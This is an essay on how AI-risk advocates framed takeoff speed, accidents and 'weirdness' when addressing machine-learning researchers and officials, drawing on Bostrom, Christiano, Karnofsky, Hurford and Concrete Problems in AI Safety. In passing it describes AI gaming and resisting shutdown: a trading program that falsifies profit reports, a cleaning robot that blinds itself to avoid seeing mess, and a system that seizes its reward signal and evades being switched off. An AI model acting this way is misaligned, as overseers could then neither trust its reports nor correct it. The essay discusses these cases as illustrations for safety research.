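# Respectability and gradual framings of AI risk in outreach to researchers and governments

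## What the question is: takeoff speed, accident risk and outreach

AI risk, in its most serious form, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The idea became widely known in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. People who shared the worry then had to explain it to the two groups best placed to act on it: machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems, and government officials, who can fund or regulate that work. Many in both groups found talk of a sudden superintelligence outlandish.

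Much of the outreach that followed described the danger in more ordinary terms. Some advocates spoke of accidents, much like the faults that engineers already find in software. Others said the change would come gradually, and many did not discuss its speed. Three questions follow: did advocates choose these terms because they sounded respectable, did the terms persuade anyone, and did the people using them come to believe something different?

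### Fast and slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, he classed a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

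His argument starts from a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, because success attracts money and talent. It would grow further after a point he calls crossover, when the machine does most of the work of improving itself and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much, because a machine that can read could absorb the internet quickly and its owners could buy it more hardware. Together these changes would produce explosive growth, and in a fast takeoff people would hardly have time to notice it, let alone respond.

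One participant in the reading group doubted this, asking why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. If developers use up such easy gains early, less remains for a sudden jump. Large language models were later trained on most of the internet while still below human level.

People now use "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" more loosely than Bostrom did. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay that looks back at the classic sudden scenario, describes a takeoff lasting days, weeks or perhaps months. "Fast takeoff" now commonly means anything in that range, with little warning. "Slow takeoff" means one that takes years and has large visible effects on the world before the most dangerous systems exist.

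In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), made the best-known attempt to define "slow" precisely. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than ordinary economic growth. It would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme, which AI Impacts, a research group, presents alongside Christiano's definition.

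A worked example makes this easier to see. The discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a model in which world output is just human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Let human output start at 100 and grow by 3 per cent a year, and let AI output start at 1.4:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the past year |
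|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before it first doubles in a single year, so this takeoff is slow. But someone in year 2 sees an economy growing by 11 per cent, about as fast as China's grew in its boom years, and three years later machines produce three-quarters of all output.

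The example is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. The example fails this second test because its first two-year doubling begins soon after year 2, when output has grown by only about 40 per cent over the previous eight years. In this model the boundary is roughly a tripling every year, and anything faster counts as a fast takeoff.

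*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still not something you would want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

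Listeners also tend to hear "slow takeoff" as "a long way off", when the term describes the shape of the curve and not its date. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon (2024) argued that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because AI at each stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon expected policymakers to misunderstand the term. An official who hears that takeoff will be slow could reasonably conclude that there is no hurry, even if the speaker meant a four-year takeoff starting now.

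### Accident risk and misuse risk

By the late 2010s, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into accident risk, where an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its designers did not intend, and misuse risk, where people deliberately use AI for bad ends. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave typical examples of each: a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes, and faked video made for political disruption.

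Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse left a great deal out. If AI lets one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even though no system has malfunctioned or been misused. They called this kind of danger structural, and found some of it in ordinary accidents too. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

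The word "accident" commits a speaker to very little, which is what matters most about it for outreach. Its definition depends on intention, not on how large the harm is or how quickly it comes, so it covers both a dented bumper and human extinction.

People who worry about extinction do use it that way. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" excuses developers, who should have foreseen a catastrophe that follows from reckless deployment. (X-risk means existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably final.) Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that he needed a word for the case where an artificial general intelligence kills every human and the people who turned it on did not want that. Rob Bensinger, another participant, also counted such disasters as accidents, even when the builder had been trying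 to become a dictator and lost control of the machine.

Neither of them was softening their claims. Byrnes had found that newcomers kept assuming he meant deliberate misuse, because the alternative sounded like science fiction to them, and he wanted a term that would make his strange claim clear.

Listeners may still misunderstand the worry. Krueger expected people to match it either to a film plot about a machine that wakes up and goes rogue, or to "boring old robustness problems", the routine work of making software cope with unfamiliar inputs. One reader of Krueger's essay thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounds too minor for the destruction of a universe, since people also use it for breaking a plate. Accident framing is more likely to make the risk sound minor than the word alone, because it presents AI risk as unintended behaviour of engineered systems, continuous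 with faults seen today.

### Leaving speed out, saying "accident", and saying "slow"

People discussing outreach often fail to distinguish between leaving out takeoff speed, describing AI risk in terms of accidents, and claiming that takeoff will be slow. A hypothetical example shows why the differences matter.

Anna is a researcher who expects takeoff to last about a week. She gives a talk to engineers about a trading program that earns reward for reported profit and learns to falsify its reports. She asks for better ways to detect such faults and never mentions takeoff. Nothing in the talk is false, and a talk about one fault need not include a forecast. If she is right about takeoff, the fault matters even more, because nobody will be able to repair it afterward.

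Over coffee, an engineer asks what she is worried about in the long run. She says she is worried about an accident in which a powerful system pursues an objective that its designers specified badly. She believes this answer too. She thinks the accident would kill everyone within days, which the word "accident" does not rule out.

She then adds that society will have years to watch the problem grow and to fix it. She has now asserted a slow takeoff, which she doesn't believe in.

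So a person who expects a fast takeoff can sincerely talk about accidents without mentioning speed, though she may not be candid. If Anna kept quiet about the week-long takeoff because she thought the engineers would laugh, that was strategic framing, because she chose what to say for its effect on the audience and not for its place in her own reasons. She may even have known that they would leave picturing a smaller danger than the one she had in mind. But she would have given the same talk, word for word, if she had only wanted help with the trading program. A public document that never mentions superintelligence is therefore weak evidence about what its writers privately believe.

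Public gradualism is weak evidence too, in this case because many people who say takeoff will be slow believe it. Christiano is the obvious example, though even he is less of a gradualist than his reputation suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes him as defending gradualism against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, but reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Someone with those odds can honestly tell an official that takeoff will probably be slow. Dropping the "probably" would overstate his view and leave out a substantial chance, about one in three, that there will be very little warning.

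### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

The suspicion about respectable framings contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Advocates chose gradual or accident-style descriptions because they sounded respectable.
2. Those descriptions won over researchers and officials.
3. Using them changed what advocates privately believed.

The first claim is about respectability pressure, the loss of credibility, funding or access that a speaker expects from stating a view the audience finds outlandish. The best evidence would be a draft, an email or a later recollection in which someone admits to choosing plainer wording to avoid ridicule. Inconsistency between audiences would be weaker evidence, for example if someone described a sudden takeoff to friends and a gradual one to officials in the same month. The claim would be less plausible if advocates gave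 the same reasons in private as in public, or if they expected a gradual takeoff before they had any sceptical audience to please.

A serious rival explanation is that advocates picked concrete problems because they could study them. In 2016 nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence, but anyone with a decent computer could run one on a program that cheats at its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives this as a reason, describing its problems as "ready for experimentation today". Either motive would usually produce the same paper, so the paper alone doesn't reveal the motive. The motives lead to different choices when a problem sounds strange but can be tested, such as whether a system will resist being switched off. A writer who mainly wants something to study keeps that problem on the list, while one who mainly wants to sound sensible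 is tempted to drop it. One person can also have both motives, in which case the question is how much each one mattered.

The best way to test a claim about persuasion would be to give different descriptions of AI risk to randomly chosen groups of researchers or officials and measure their concern afterwards. A rise in concern since 2016 is weak evidence by itself that outreach worked, because AI improved greatly over the same years, and researchers may have changed their minds after seeing that progress. It also matters what the audience came to believe. An engineer can agree that AI accidents deserve attention while thinking only of self-driving cars, and a survey would wrongly count that engineer as persuaded unless it asked specifically about catastrophe. If blunt descriptions work as well as cautious ones, or if people agree only about everyday faults, that would be evidence against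 the second claim.

Private belief is the hardest to observe. Self-persuasion is a change in a speaker's own belief caused by arguing for a position or wording it for others. It would appear as a drift in private belief towards the speaker's public position, without new evidence about AI to explain it. Detecting it requires private estimates dated before and after the speaker adopted that position, and few people keep such records.

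Christiano's published odds are about the closest thing the takeoff debate has to a record of private belief, but they are hard to interpret. In a reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who is evidently Christiano wrote that he had given a fast takeoff 30 per cent when he proposed the definition and would now give it 40 to 50. If arguing for gradualism in public had shifted his beliefs, that number should have fallen. But he also wrote that almost all of this probability now lay on cases close to the boundary and that his odds of a truly abrupt jump had kept falling, to below 10 per cent, so in that sense his view had become more gradual. He was also posting on a public forum, so even these numbers are not quite what a person would say in private.

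## The cost of sounding outlandish and the idea of a weirdness budget

People who warned about superintelligence in the mid-2010s soon got used to a joke from Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng didn't mind if others formed committees to study the question, but he didn't want to sit on one.

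Ng had been comparing evil AI to overpopulation on Mars for at least a year. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* has a longer version that gives his reasoning. Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, he argued, with people dying of pollution, but nobody can do anything productive about that today. Some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on that either. He was still using the line when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

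Ng's joke makes the worry sound silly, and a junior researcher who heard it from someone of his standing might hesitate to raise the subject. But the joke also contains an argument, that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet. An advocate who replied with an experiment that a graduate student could run this year would be answering that argument, even if they were also afraid of looking foolish.

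The comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is also much more convincing if takeoff is slow. A Martian city would fill up over generations, and its residents would see the crowding coming. People who expect a fast takeoff think there may be no such warning, which is the most direct reason not to wait. So advocates who left out speed to seem sensible gave up one of the best replies to the best-known objection.

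Other researchers shared Ng's attitude. In 2016 the White House held four symposia on AI, and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, watched all of them. In *Transcript*, a podcast interview, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues and that they definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence. But when they described their own research, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered for advanced systems too.

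This is one advocate's impression, and she gave no count. If she was right, the researchers objected much more to the time horizon than to the problems, and a speaker who never mentioned the horizon could expect them to listen. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had attended one of the symposia, made a similar point on the same podcast. He said that since many people care mostly about the short term, it was fair to look for actions that would help in both the short and long term.

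### What a funder feared and what it found

Holden Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority. Its plans depended on good researchers wanting to take part, so he had a practical reason to care how they would react. In May 2016, his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described how outreach could backfire. Publicity about the risks could produce crude media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. Researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He thought publicity had already contributed to bad coverage. He also worried that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading researchers would make people take all such work less seriously.

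His staff then spent a couple of months looking for the hostility. They contacted AI researchers they didn't already know well and made a special effort to find sceptics. By the time he wrote, they had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. They met only "a couple" of strong sceptics, fewer than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question and seemed broadly supportive of the plans.

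A few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 conversations probably understate the opposition. Two of the 25 researchers, or 8 per cent, were strong sceptics. In the worst case, if all ten researchers who didn't take part were also strong sceptics, the figure would be 12 out of 35, or 34 per cent, but some of the ten may simply not have found a date. On the other hand, academics have a reason to be polite to someone who might fund them. Even so, the staff had looked for critics and mostly found people who hadn't thought about AI risk.

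Advocates probably feared a larger penalty for sounding outlandish than they would have met, at least in a private conversation. A public meeting may have been harsher. But fear is enough to change what people write, and Karnofsky was open about choosing his words with care. He listed a communications strategy among his team's recent work and wanted to avoid making AI seem more threatening than beneficial.

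Despite his mild wording, he stated the strange part openly. He wrote of "accident risks" and said in the same paragraph that they could become global catastrophes. His example was a system that takes control of its own reward signal and then avoids being shut down for as long as possible. He also said he thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall.

Karnofsky's treatment of job loss also counts against the idea that advocates simply preferred gradual stories. Ng had named job loss as the thing to worry about, which made it about the most respectable AI risk. Karnofsky ranked it below accidents and misuse, partly because it would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, and partly because he thought it less extreme and less neglected. He added that rapid, unexpected progress could make all the risks worse. But he was choosing what to fund, and a funder could pick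 a risk for its severity and still describe it gently.

### Weirdness points

Advocates already had a name, the weirdness budget, for the trade-off Karnofsky was facing. Peter Hurford, a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, had popularised it two years earlier in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). Hurford argued that a speaker can voice only a few strange ideas before listeners stop taking any of them seriously.

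Hurford gave three psychological reasons why outlandish ideas meet resistance. People tend to reject an idea that sounds absurd even when the evidence for it is strong. They are slower to believe something that few others believe. They also judge a person's other traits by the one they notice, so one odd opinion makes the whole person seem odd. Ordinary traits likewise make a person seem more ordinary, so he told advocates to dress conventionally and hold ordinary views on most things. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to an AI charity, go vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. He guessed that they would do much better if they picked one.

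He wrote that he was sceptical himself and that the evidence was not all that strong, and he asked for a literature review and some market research.

Hurford's post suggested that, for the sake of credibility, effective altruists might leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about superintelligence, and not talk about it much at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation. This is good evidence that pressure to seem respectable influenced advocates' thinking, but the suggestion was tentative, and the post doesn't show that anyone followed it.

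He recommended omission, while leaving MIRI free to go on talking. He did not mention takeoff speed or accidents. His closest advice to accident framing was a general tip to promote more normal policies that are "almost as good", such as reforming a tax credit for low earners when one really wants a universal basic income. The AI equivalent would be asking for more reliable machine learning when one really wants the world to prepare for superintelligence. Whether that is almost as good depends on how much of the preparation consists of making machine learning reliable, and people who worry about AI disagree about that.

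After Hurford published, a reader told him that social psychologists already had a term for this, "idiosyncrasy credit", which Edwin Hollander introduced in 1958. In Hollander's account, group members build up credit by being competent and meeting the group's expectations, and use it up by departing from those expectations. A member with plenty of credit can deviate and still lead, but one who runs out loses influence and perhaps their place in the group.

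Hollander was describing members of a group, but many early advocates were outsiders to machine learning. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Yudkowsky has no degree. Neither started with much credit among machine-learning researchers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had a great deal, and could say many of the same things with less risk to his reputation.

### When is a strange claim worth stating?

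Suppose Anna, the imaginary researcher who expects a week-long takeoff, speaks to 100 engineers. Her modest claim is that learning systems need better tests for cheating, and her strange claim is that a powerful system that cheats could kill everyone. Suppose 40 engineers would accept the modest claim if she made it alone. If she made both claims, only 25 would accept the modest one, and 5 of those would also accept the strange one.

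Count an engineer who accepts only the modest claim as worth 1, in whatever units Anna cares about, and let *v* be the extra value of one who accepts the strange claim too. Anna gets 40 by staying quiet and 25 + 5*v* by speaking up. Speaking up is better if 5*v* is more than 15, so *v* has to be more than 3. In general, she should state the strange claim if

*v* > modest acceptances lost ÷ strange acceptances gained

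The size of *v* depends on how far the modest claim leads people to the same actions as the strange one. If Anna thinks tests for cheating would also catch the dangerous system, *v* is small, because an engineer who builds them has done most of what she wants, whatever the engineer believes about extinction. If she thinks a fast takeoff calls for preparations that nobody would make to guard against a faulty trading program, *v* could be 50. It is probably larger for officials than for engineers, because a test for cheating may also work on more powerful systems, but a rule about trading software does nothing to prepare a government for a week-long takeoff.

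The advocates with the strangest beliefs often have the most to gain from stating them, because a modest version of their message is the least useful to them.

The other two numbers depend on who is speaking and who else will speak to the same people. Suppose ten other advocates will later make modest claims to Anna's engineers. If her talk puts the engineers off, each of the ten might lose 2 acceptances. If it instead makes the others sound reasonable by comparison, each might gain 1.

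| Situation | Modest acceptances lost | Strange acceptances gained | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's first talk | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| The same talk after she has earned the engineers' respect | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| First talk, and ten other advocates lose 2 each | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| First talk, and ten other advocates gain 1 each | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Karnofsky was worried about the third row. A speaker who considers only her own audience will speak up whenever *v* is above 3, but everyone together would be better off if she spoke up only when *v* was above 7.

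Staying quiet about AI risk is also risky, because the engineers may find out that advocates worry about it. In *How nervous should we be about talking about/recommending action on AI risk?*, the science writer Tom Chivers agreed that AI risk uses up many more weirdness points than deworming children, and he would not have put MIRI on a list of three charities for people new to effective altruism. But he thought that advocates who pretend not to worry about AI look, like Scientologists, as though they are hiding something behind a friendly facade.

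Suppose only 10 of the engineers would still accept Anna's modest claim if they discovered what she really thinks. If the chance of discovery is *c*, an average of 40 − 30*c* engineers will accept the claim when she stays silent. At *c* = 0.5 that is 25, the same number as if she had been candid, but she has persuaded nobody of the strange claim. Many of the people who worried about AI had spent years writing about it on public websites, so their chance of being discovered was not small.

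The arithmetic also casts doubt on the "set amount" in Hurford's title. Suppose each additional strange claim leaves 70 per cent of the audience still listening, and every claim persuades the same share of those who are left at the end. The total persuaded is then proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ for *n* claims, which gives 0.70 for one claim, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four, so three is best. The best number is one or two if each claim drives away half the audience, and nine or ten if it drives away a tenth. In this model there is no fixed stock of points, and the attention lost with each claim depends on the audience. One of Hurford's readers said much the same, that a speaker can always choose to be weirder but loses attention by doing so.

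### Earning credit, and persuading without it

Several of Hurford's readers also objected that people can earn points as well as spend them, and Hurford agreed. Hollander had found something similar in an experiment published in 1960. He placed someone secretly working for him in groups of engineering students who had to solve 15 problems together. This person was right most of the time but broke the group's agreed procedures, from the start in some groups and only later in others. He had more influence when he had followed the procedures first. This supports making the modest claim first and the strange one once people trust the speaker, which is roughly what Chivers recommended.

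In Hollander's groups, though, everyone found out after each problem whether the confederate had been right. Nobody could check a forecast about superintelligence that quickly, so an advocate in 2016 had to earn credit another way, and publishing good machine-learning research was an obvious one.

Another reader thought Hurford had the wrong audience in mind. The reader argued that a radical idea first needs a few powerful supporters, such as Elon Musk or the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that such people often judge an idea by its content. They might even listen only to people who hold some unorthodox views. In Anna's sums, she would lose few acceptances of her modest claims with such an audience and gain many acceptances of her strange ones. Hurford replied that famous people can be weird because they have already proved themselves, and that he was writing for ordinary members talking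 to their friends. That answers a slightly different point, since the reader was talking about famous listeners, not famous speakers.

A later commenter objected that "weird" lumps together several bad impressions, such as that a person is unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic. These impressions call for different remedies. Ng thought work on AI risk was unrealistic, in the sense that nobody could make progress on it. More conventional dress and grooming would not have changed his mind, but a good experiment might have.

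Several readers also doubted that advocates needed the warning, since most people already worry about social approval. One newcomer to the movement wrote that the idea of weirdness points had mainly made them more afraid to do anything. Karnofsky's conversations give this doubt some support, because he and his colleagues met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested what happens when people keep repeating a strange claim. They put four participants in a room with two confederates, showed them 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and asked each person to name the colour aloud. When both confederates called every slide green, the participants said "green" 8.42 per cent of the time. When the confederates called 24 slides green and the other 12 blue, the figure fell to 1.25 per cent. Without confederates, it was 0.25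 per cent.

In a second part of the study, participants privately judged colours ranging from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent confederates called more of the ambiguous shades green, and the shift was larger in groups where nobody had agreed with the confederates aloud. A persistent minority may therefore change minds without getting any visible agreement, and an advocate who judges their influence by such agreement could underestimate it.

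The result favours saying the same strange thing to everyone over having one version for friends and another for officials, though it suggests that a strange claim might win over only a few people. Moscovici and his colleagues didn't check whether participants trusted the confederates less about anything else, which is the loss of trust that Anna's weirdness budget is about. People also have less at stake in the colour of a slide than in the safety of their own field.

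Research on radical flanks, the more extreme factions of a movement, comes closer to measuring the cost to other advocates. One of Hurford's readers had argued that extremists help moderates, as when vegans make vegetarians seem normal or people who demand a total ban on smoking make an indoor ban seem mild. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. All participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderate group, which seemed less radical by comparison even though its description had not changed.

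Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics such as property destruction, but a radical agenda alone did not have that effect. In the mid-2010s, the people warning about superintelligence had an outlandish belief but used ordinary tactics, mostly books, papers and blog posts. This evidence suggests they would have done little to raise support for moderates.

A study outside the laboratory found a small effect in the same direction. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, though the COP27 climate summit that month could account for some of this small rise. The radical groups themselves usually lose support. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg,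 Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

These studies suggest that the weirdness budget is real but that its size varies a great deal. None of them tested claims about AI, so separate evidence is needed on whether speaking plainly about AI works.

One of Hurford's readers also described how a movement could divide the work. A researcher who rarely deals with the public can exceed the weirdness budget, as long as allies later make up for it by "clarifying and softening" the arguments. The reader thought that Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had done this for Yudkowsky by lending his arguments their academic prestige. On this view, a softened description helps the original claim get a hearing. Another reader warned that people who make their ideas more palatable may lose track of what is true.

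### How advocates came to see the advice

By 2022 Hurford had changed his mind about the advice, or at least about when it applied. He wrote that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. He thought effective altruism had needed to look normal in 2014 but now had enough credibility to be weird, and that weirdness had drawn attention to neglected ideas such as AI risk.

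Others in the field were still divided. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Six thought it communicated badly. Four said that some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and one explicitly disagreed. Complaints included Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong. Two objected to jargon and science-fiction language, which they thought made the field seem like a cult.

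David Krueger held the opposite view. He told McLean that advocates were too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which gets attention and states the concern clearly. He also thought it highly plausible that AI could go from merely disruptive to running amok in under a month. He is an example of the awkward result in Anna's sums, because he considers a fast takeoff plausible and sees more to gain from saying the strange thing.

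His expectation was not unusual. Four of the experts thought a takeoff of months or less was likely, and one thought it unlikely. So after years of accident-style outreach, some of the people doing the work still expected a sudden takeoff. The interviews can't show how common this view was, because McLean counted only people who brought a point up, and nobody from MIRI was available to take part. All 17 experts took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the four who say that weird messengers put people off are insiders guessing how outsiders react, as Hurford was.

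The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the movement's leaders spent the next few years trying to repair its image. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, came to think this was a mistake. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) complained of a "PR mentality", in which people ask what is good for the brand instead of what is true and important. He thought it had failed even as public relations, since its main result was less online debate. He also argued that a bit more controversy would do the movement little harm, because it would now be controversial whatever it did.

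Hollander's theory implies the opposite. In his account, someone who has nearly run out of credit is in the most danger, because one more deviation can end their influence. MacAskill assumes that the damage levels off. Which of them is right probably depends on the listener, since one more outlandish claim matters little to a critic who has already dismissed the movement but can put off an official who is still deciding whether to return a call.

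In May 2026 hbesceli, a former staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the organisation that looks after the movement, took the criticism further in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*. The essay quoted CEA's aim of "honest and positive messaging" and asked what happens when something true and relevant about the movement isn't positive. hbesceli argued that a community that manages its image will tend to lose the people who care most about accuracy. The essay also pointed out that FTX had damaged trust, and that people had partly been right to withdraw it. The idea of weirdness points doesn't account for that loss of trust, because it came from fraud rather than from seeming strange.

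A communications professional replied that newcomers don't care about an accurate picture, "warts and all", and that a movement has to simplify a lot before anyone will listen. CEA's head of growth mainly discussed growth in response, and said that a question helps nobody unless someone acts on it.

*EA should do more to shape its public narrative* argues for more image-making, because if the movement doesn't tell its own story, its critics will. It gives the example of a friend who, when effective altruism came up, asked whether that was "the FTX thing". The sharpest response was that the biggest danger is being cool, because a fashionable movement attracts people who want money and status, and then has a reputation to defend, which tempts everyone to shade the truth. On this view, which reverses Hurford's reasoning, a little strangeness protects the movement by keeping such people out.

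By the autumn of 2026, the penalty for sounding outlandish had reached national politics. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) described accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour against the movement. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now the head of Anthropic, is widely seen as an important figure in the movement's early days, but eNCA noted that he now denies any link to it.

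Some effective altruists felt that they were being judged for other people's claims. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) wrote that the movement, which had paid for bednets and campaigned for cheaper housing, was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. Many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't hold that view, according to Olvera. This looks much more like the third row of Anna's table than the fourth.

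The ridicule had not changed much since Ng's joke. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asked readers to imagine that drone safety had developed the way AI safety did. Most of the money goes to oddball bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people until all life is extinct. The serious people in the parody are aeronautical engineers in sensible khaki trousers, who study accidents in which drones hit passenger jets or fall on someone's head.

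## The 2016 paper that presented AI risk as a problem of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues released in June 2016, treated AI risk as an engineering problem and illustrated it with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Three of its six authors worked at Google, one at OpenAI, and the other two at Stanford and Berkeley.

### Accidents and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Like accident risk in general, this definition puts no upper limit on the harm, but it requires a designer, because behavior is unintended only if someone intended the system to do something else.

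They classify accidents by where the design goes wrong. A learning system needs an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing, and the designer may write the wrong one. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be fine and the system may learn badly. These mistakes lead to five research problems:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
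|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through |
| Reward hacking | The system can score well by cheating | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Safe exploration | Trial and error is dangerous | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
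| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training data | Clean an office with methods it learned in a factory |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests remedies and experiments for each problem. It also explains how the remedies could fail, and some of these failures would be alarming in a powerful system. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot by *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. The robot would then leave the vase alone, but it would also try to stop anyone else from moving it, because the penalty applies whoever causes the change. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can also cause damage if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

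Another idea is to penalise a robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment. This is roughly the number of bits of information that the robot's choice of actions could carry about what happens next. A robot that can either press a button that cuts off power to a million homes or leave it alone has only two actions to choose from, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A harmless robot scores far higher if somebody is writing down everything it does, so it would receive the larger penalty.

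The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It says that public discussion of accidents has concentrated on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. It argues that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It cites Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, two computer scientists who had criticised Bostrom's book on these grounds.

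"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't deny that the extreme scenarios could happen. Its claim is about how it is "most productive to frame accident risk", and the word "frame" shows that this was a choice of description.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later groups Bostrom and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and notes that MIRI had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level". The heading put some distance between the authors and people whom many machine-learning researchers found outlandish, but the section also directed readers to those people's work. The conclusion calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and describes the risk of larger ones as harder to judge but still worth preparing for.

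### From closed eyes to a locked door

Reward hacking is the best example of how a household nuisance and a catastrophe can be the same problem. Suppose an office has ten messes, and a robot loses a point per minute for each mess it can see. If it cleans one mess a minute, it loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second and so on, for a total of 55, whereas it loses none if it closes its eyes.

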